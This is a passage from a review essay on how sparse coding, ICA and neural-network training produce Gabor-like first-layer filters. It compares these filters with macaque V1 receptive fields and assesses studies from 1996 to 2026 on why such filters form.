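| Aspect ratio (length to width) | p > 0.47 | assumed ratio of envelope width to central strip |
| Peak spatial frequency | p < 0.001 | free scale, but no choice of it helps |

In the first four results, the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the distributions agree. The length result concerns only the shape of the histogram, because van Hateren and van der Schaaf scaled the axis to give a good match. For the aspect ratio, they had to convert the monkey data by assuming that a receptive field's envelope is three times as wide as its central strip. The two bandwidths are better evidence because they are measured in octaves and degrees, which do not depend on pixel size.

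The error bars made all four tests easier to pass, because van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the standard deviation between image sets, which is much larger than the uncertainty of the overall average. They chose this because pictures of a grassy waterside and pictures from inside a wood gave visibly different filters, and it is unclear which scenes a monkey's cortex should match. Still, a theory that allows this much variation is hard to refute by comparing histograms.

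They also excluded the roughly 30 percent of filters in the early runs that had no orientation, treating them as artifacts of the pixel grid. Later they dropped the weakest quarter of the principal components before running ICA. All the resulting filters were oriented, and the histograms barely changed, so the exclusion did not create the four matches. But both procedures removed unoriented filters from the comparison.

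The grid affected the results. The filters favored horizontal and vertical orientations even when van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle, which removes any preferred orientation from the scenes.

The ICA filters clearly failed to match macaque cells in peak spatial frequency. The cells cover a wide range of scales, while the filters crowded near the finest scale that the pixels allow. Lewicki and Olshausen saw the same tendency in their set of 144 functions, 117 of which fell into the highest of three frequency bands and only 4 into the lowest. They suggested that physiologists may have missed many cells tuned to fine detail because these are harder to isolate with an electrode. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought it more likely that the model needed to include time.

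### Video and color

van Hateren and Ruderman (1998), in *Independent component analysis of natural image sequences*, applied ICA to video. The components looked like moving edges and bars, and the filters like gratings drifting behind a stationary Gaussian window. These filters covered a range of spatial scales, where still images had given only the finest. The earlier paper's preliminary analysis had linked the coarse filters to fast motion. That makes sense, because a pattern's flicker rate is its speed multiplied by its spatial frequency, so at high speeds only coarse patterns change slowly enough for a camera to follow.

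So the failure on still images came at least partly from leaving out motion. But according to *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, the video models' responses tend to rise and fall symmetrically in time, whereas those of real neurons are asymmetric.

Patrik Hoyer and Hyvärinen extended ICA to color photographs in 2000. The learned patterns fell into three groups: light against dark, red against green, and blue against yellow. The method had no built-in separation of brightness and color, so color-selective filters can arise from the statistics of color images alone. The exact hues depend on the preprocessing. When the input first passes through center-surround filters and then splits into separate channels for increases and decreases, as in the retina, ICA gives color preferences that are spread more evenly, as they are in cortex.

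### Receptive fields that the models missed

Two sets of receptive fields can have matching histograms for one property and still combine properties differently. In 2002 Ringach compared the whole shapes of receptive fields he had recorded in macaques with the filters from both ICA and sparse coding. The filters had more alternating light and dark strips than the cells' fields, and neither method produced the blob-like fields, broadly tuned for orientation, that are common in monkey V1. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* also treats these differences as important, although it reports that the same family of methods gives filters similar to binocular simple cells when trained on stereo pairs.

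Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer replied in 2007 that the models had used the wrong kind of sparseness. The 1996 penalty grows with the strength of each coefficient, whereas Rehn and Sommer's network limited the number of active units and penalized strong and weak responses equally. When trained on natural images, it learned the blob-like fields missing from the earlier models as well as the elongated ones. In 2011 Joel Zylberberg, Jason Murphy and Michael DeWeese obtained a similar variety from a network of spiking neurons. Their learning rule changed each connection using only information available at that connection, which also answered the objection that such learning needs signals a real synapse would not have.

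These are good replies, but they came after Ringach had published his data. "Sparse" can refer to several different penalties, and the choice of penalty changes the shapes a model predicts. Sparse coding in general predicts localized, oriented fields, but reproducing the mixture of shapes found in monkeys requires a more specific assumption.

### How much redundancy do oriented filters remove?

A different objection is that redundancy reduction may not explain why cortex has oriented cells, because oriented filters reduce redundancy only slightly more than other whitening filters do. Matthias Bethge measured this in 2006 for patches from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels. All the decorrelating transforms he tried performed within about 5 percent of one another, and the extra gain from ICA was always below 2 percent.

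Other estimates of the extra gain had varied widely, and some were above 100 percent. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) repeated the comparison with three measures and found that ICA had only a small advantage over PCA on each. They also fitted a two-parameter distribution that is the same in every direction, and it described the images better than the ICA model did.

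Under such a distribution the coefficients are sparse however the filters are rotated, and they tend to be large together, for example because some patches have more contrast than others. No rotation can remove that dependence. Bell and Sejnowski's kurtosis figures are consistent with this, since whitening filters without localized edges already reached about 4. The rise to 10 shows that natural images have preferred directions, but most of the remaining dependence does not come from them.

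Lewicki and Olshausen had found a somewhat larger benefit. They estimated that 8 × 8 patches needed 5.43 bits per pixel with PCA, 4.80 with ICA and 4.69 with their own complete set of learned functions. But they started from whitened images, which had already lost most of their correlation, so the same saving looks larger as a percentage. Doubling the number of functions raised the estimate to 6.28 bits, so overcompleteness did not support the argument from compression either.

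The best linear filters by this criterion are still oriented, but the objection makes redundancy reduction a weak explanation of why a brain would have them. Barlow's revised view of 2001, that a good code makes hidden redundancy obvious, does not depend on a large saving in bits.

Sparse coding remains the usual starting point for theories of simple cells, though few would now call it a complete model of V1. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026), Yun, Belsten and colleagues, including Olshausen, call sparse coding's assumption of independent coefficients "a severe limitation", because edges in real scenes line up into contours. When they let the model learn how its units should influence one another, units representing aligned edges came to excite each other, much as horizontal connections in V1 link neurons with similar orientation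 preferences.

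## 2006 to 2026: how the first layers of image networks came to be read

While physiologists compared learned filters with cells, computer scientists began to want such filters for recognizing objects. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to train a network of many layers without labels, one layer at a time, with each layer learning to model the output of the one below. Researchers called this kind of training unsupervised feature learning. The bottom layer had to model raw pixels, as sparse coding and ICA do, so several groups borrowed the objectives of those two methods.

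In 2009, Honglak Lee and colleagues added a sparseness penalty to a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. In 2011, Quoc Le and colleagues modified ICA so that it could learn more filters than the input has dimensions. Both methods learned Gabor-like filters from natural images, and researchers took such filters as a sign that an algorithm was working.

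### Many algorithms, similar filters

Learning Gabor-like filters, though, does little to show that one algorithm is better than another. In 2011 Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, trained five algorithms on whitened patches from Olshausen and Field's ten photographs: ICA, sparse coding, K-means, and two kinds of neural network, the sparse autoencoder and the restricted Boltzmann machine. All five learned localized, bandpass filters, and none was decisively better than the others at matching macaque cells.

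They also had the same shortcomings. They failed to reproduce the cells' range of preferred spatial frequencies, as ICA had also failed to do in 1998, and the blob-like fields that Ringach had found in monkeys.

The same algorithms did fairly well on other senses. Saxe and colleagues collected data on touch by dusting objects with white powder and photographing the gloves of volunteers who had grasped them. From 1,248 such grasps, the algorithms learned receptive fields confined to a single finger, like those in the corresponding part of monkey cortex, while principal components typically spanned several fingers.

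However, Saxe and colleagues chose the five algorithms because each learns a sparse representation and was already known to give Gabor-like filters, so the five were not a fair sample of learning algorithms. Saxe and colleagues also trained about 60,000 models and reported the best-fitting settings for each algorithm. The study shows that the details of a sparse method matter little, but it can't show that sparseness is unnecessary.

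Coates, Lee and Ng reached a similar view in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* by comparing how well images could be classified using features learned by sparse autoencoders, sparse Boltzmann machines, K-means and Gaussian mixtures. Simple settings, such as the number of features, appeared to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

In their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville warned that learning edge detectors from natural images is not enough to single out one algorithm as the brain's, because so many algorithms do it.

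### A network trained only to classify

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012, extended the puzzle to networks trained without a sparse objective. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from about 1.3 million labeled ImageNet examples. Its training penalized wrong answers and had no term for sparse activity or for reconstructing the image. Yet many of its first-layer filters, which cover 11 × 11 pixels in three color channels, became oriented stripes, and others became blobs of color. ICA had also produced both achromatic and color-selective patterns from color photographs.

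Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, pointed out that AlexNet, Lee's model and Le's model had learned similar first layers from very different objectives. They therefore called these features "general", meaning that they do not depend on a particular task or dataset. They added that when a network trained on natural images learns anything else in its first layer, people suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings. This suspicion probably makes the filters look more universal than they are, since researchers who suspect a bug are likely to retrain the network before publishing.

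To measure generality, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's categories at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the categories. A network trained entirely on that half reached 62.5 percent accuracy. Copying one or two layers barely reduced accuracy, copying three reduced it slightly, and copying four or more reduced it further.

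So a first layer learned for one classification task works about equally well for another. However, the experiment did not vary the training objective, and the only evidence across different objectives is that the filters in separate papers look alike. Successful transfer also does not show that the filters have to be Gabor-like to be useful.

### The same spectrum from random labels

In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) tested whether a classifier learns these filters because they help it recognize objects. They trained networks on labels unrelated to the pictures. A network can memorize such labels, but no feature of real objects helps it do so.

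They compared first layers by their energy profiles. If $\mathbf u_i$ is a principal component of the image patches and $\mathbf w_k$ is one of $K$ filters, the profile is

$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mathbf w_k\cdot\mathbf u_i)^2$$

The principal components are roughly waves, so the profile shows how sensitive the whole set of filters is to each spatial frequency. It peaked at intermediate frequencies in trained networks but was nearly flat for random starting filters. Networks trained on true labels and on random labels had similar profiles, which usefulness for recognizing objects can't explain. The profiles correlated at 0.90 and 0.91 on two collections of small object photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and at 0.96 on a collection of faces.

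Chowers and Weiss explained the profile with a much simpler network, which has one layer of filters, no nonlinearity, and an output averaged over all positions. Suppose that the labels are uncorrelated with each principal component, and let $\lambda_i^2$ be the power of the patches along component $i$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, starting from very small weights, the profile is proportional to

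$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

A made-up example with $\eta=0.005$ shows how the peak moves:

| Training steps | Coarse, $\lambda=10$ | Middle, $\lambda=1$ | Fine, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| no limit | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |

At first the network is most sensitive to coarse structure, because natural images contain more of it. With unlimited training, its sensitivity to each frequency becomes inversely proportional to that frequency's strength in the images, which is whitening. If training stops between these two stages, sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. The formula's predictions correlated with the profiles of real, nonlinear networks at 0.90 to 0.96, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of training steps that fitted best.

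They also tested a case in which the theory predicts that true and random labels will give different results. When they relabeled images by their energy along one principal component, the correlation between the two profiles fell to around zero.

This is good evidence, but only about the spectrum of the first layer. An orthogonal transformation of the filter set, such as the rotation $Q$ that whitening leaves free, doesn't change the energy profile. The patch-wide waves, one-pixel spots and localized edges that whiten natural images therefore all have the same profile, so no result about profiles can explain why a network learns edges instead of waves or spots.

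The simplified network couldn't learn a varied set of filters anyway, because every filter receives the same update and ends up as its random starting values plus one shared pattern. The formula determines the strength of that pattern at each frequency, but its signs depend on chance correlations between patches and labels, so nothing would align the waves to form an edge.

### How much a trained first layer helps

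Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained everything above it. On CIFAR-10, deep VGG-type networks did almost as well this way as with a trained first layer, and the gap shrank as the networks got deeper. On ImageNet, however, Yosinski and colleagues had found that random filters in the first layer clearly lowered accuracy and that random filters in the first three layers brought it close to chance.

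These results can both be right. The VGG networks have 64 filters for patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, or 27 numbers. With more filters than inputs, even random filters lose little information, and later layers can recombine their outputs. AlexNet has 96 filters for patches of 363 numbers, so a random set discards most of each patch. Yosinski and colleagues cautioned that random filters might work better with other settings.

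On small images, training changes the first layers of networks substantially, even though the change isn't necessary. On ImageNet, the trained filters help, but comparing them with random filters doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from their shape. A fairer control would be filters with the same energy profile as the learned ones but with the rotation scrambled.

### When the filters form

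Localization and orientation depend on higher-order statistics. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) tested whether classifiers become sensitive to these statistics. They saved 50 snapshots each of AlexNet and two newer networks during training on ImageNet, applied each snapshot's first-layer filters to random patches, and measured the excess kurtosis of the outputs.

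It was close to zero early on, rose sharply in all three networks between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then leveled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor-like filters appeared during the same period and sharpened later.

The timing fits the idea that networks discover edges by finding non-Gaussian directions, as ICA does, but timing alone doesn't establish it. Bell and Sejnowski's patch-wide waves and one-pixel spots also had kurtotic outputs, so some of the rise in kurtosis could come from the change in spectrum that Chowers and Weiss described.

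Ricci and colleagues also tested how well stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, performs ICA. They hid one non-Gaussian direction among $d$ dimensions of otherwise Gaussian data, whitened the result, and worked out how the number of samples needed to find the direction grows with $d$. FastICA, Hyvärinen and Oja's popular algorithm, needs about $d^4$ samples. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs about $d^3$, and a version that averages the objective over filters around the current one can need only about $d^2$, provided the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data.

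For 12 × 12 patches, $d$ is 144, and these figures come to roughly 430 million, 3 million and 21,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. The task is easier on real images, where FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction in ImageNet patches with only $2d^2$ samples. Ricci and colleagues attributed this to how strongly non-Gaussian photographs are.

In these calculations, though, gradient descent is explicitly set up to maximize non-Gaussianity, whereas AlexNet was trained to label images correctly. The results make it plausible that gradient descent could find edge filters in a reasonable number of steps, but they don't explain why training for classification would produce them.

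### Localization without a sparse objective

Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt had isolated part of that problem in 2022. They trained networks on a simple task, telling signals with short-range correlations from signals with longer-range ones, and got localized fields without a sparseness criterion. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Leon Lufkin, Andrew Saxe and Erin Grant used a single artificial neuron to work out why such fields form.

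Early in training, each weight grows at a rate that depends on a local average of the weights around it. If this rate rises more than proportionally with that average, a small chance bump outgrows everything else and the neuron's receptive field becomes localized. If it rises less than proportionally, bumps level out and the receptive field becomes a wave.

Whether the fields are localized or wave-like depends largely on the distribution of single pixel values. Pixels that are always +1 or −1 have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible, and give localized fields. Sufficiently positive excess kurtosis gives waves. For one set of ±1 signals, the theory predicted the exact position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs.

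This seems to contradict ICA, which learned localized filters from data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66. But Lufkin, Saxe and Grant varied pixel kurtosis here, while the figures from Ricci and colleagues and from Bell and Sejnowski describe filter outputs. A filter adds up many pixels, so the kurtosis of its output can be very different from that of the pixels.

They also trained the neuron on elliptical distributions, in which the contours of equal probability are ellipses. It learned a sinusoid even when every filter's output had infinite kurtosis. Whitening turns the ellipses into spheres, so that no direction is more kurtotic than another. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge had fitted this kind of distribution to image patches. High kurtosis is therefore not enough for localization, which must also depend on how photographs differ from an elliptical distribution.

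It's unclear how far the single-neuron theory applies to photographs. In this theory, pixels with positive kurtosis favor waves. Whitened photographs have such pixels, but AlexNet receives unwhitened images. The learned fields also have no preferred orientation, so the theory doesn't account for part of what makes a filter look like an edge.

### First layers that are not Gabor-like

There are now clear exceptions to the claim by Yosinski and colleagues that modern networks trained on images all tend to learn Gabor-like filters or color blobs. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) studied networks that learn without labels by giving similar descriptions to two altered versions of the same picture and different descriptions to different pictures. The alterations include shifts, blurring, and changes of brightness and contrast.

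Their network had one layer of filters, a nonlinearity, an average over all positions and a final linear layer. They proved that for a range of alterations its best filters are sinusoids if the images' statistics are the same at every position. Networks they trained by gradient descent on several image collections also learned sinusoids. The reason is similar to the one for PCA. Shifting a picture doesn't change the strength of each wave, so a description based on wave strengths stays the same after the shift, and the power spectrum determines which waves to keep.

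Torralba and Weiss used natural images, convolution, a nonlinearity and gradient descent, but their filters were still waves spanning the whole patch. The form of the filters therefore also depends on the objective and the layers above them. The waves are provably the correct solution to the problem the network was given, so they can't be dismissed as a bug.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, reports a less clear-cut exception. A network with three convolutional layers reached 75 percent accuracy after ordinary training on 8,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. Its first layer consisted of patches of opposing colors, with no oriented Gabor-like patterns. Three other learning rules gave much the same result.

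Leutenegger scored the filters by how strongly their spectra peaked at one frequency. The mean score was 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 for untrained filters, with standard deviations of about 0.5. The measure is coarse and the network small, so this is weak evidence about networks of AlexNet's size. Still, the network learned to classify quite well without Gabor-like filters. The title's claim about matching brain scans turned out to depend on how the data are analyzed, but the filter analysis doesn't rely on that claim.

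### What "precursor" could mean

The filters of 1996 and 1997 are precursors of those in some image networks, in the sense that one method grew out of the other. This is true of Le's algorithm, a modified form of ICA, and largely true of Lee's network, which has a sparseness penalty. It isn't true of AlexNet's filters, because the network's training objective contains nothing from sparse coding or ICA.

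A much weaker claim, that the filters look alike, is true of AlexNet and many other networks trained on large photographs. But resemblance alone is little evidence of how the filters originated.

The more interesting claim is that the filters have a shared cause: the same structure in photographs shapes them, through learning rules that differ in most other ways. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) supports this for models of cortex. It recasts a range of models as versions of one rule,

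$$\Delta\mathbf w\propto \mathbf x\,f(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x)$$

where $\mathbf x$ is the input and $f$ is a curved function of the filter's output. As in ICA's learning rule, the curve is what lets the rule detect more than pairwise correlations. With $f(u)=u^3$, for example, the average change involves products of four pixel values. According to the paper, localized fields then need neither sparse activity nor an overcomplete set.

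Gradient descent in a classifier follows a related rule. Each patch changes a first-layer filter in proportion to the patch times an error signal that depends nonlinearly on the filter's output. The two rules aren't equivalent, because that signal also depends on the label and on every other filter. The waves that Torralba and Weiss found also show that a nonlinearity alone doesn't guarantee Gabor-like filters. A shared cause seems to me the best explanation for AlexNet's filters, but the evidence is still indirect.

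Olshausen and Field's 1996 control suggests a more direct test, which is to train the same classifier on photographs with scrambled phases. Random labels would still give it something to learn. If higher-order structure is the cause, the energy profile should survive and the localized edge filters should disappear.
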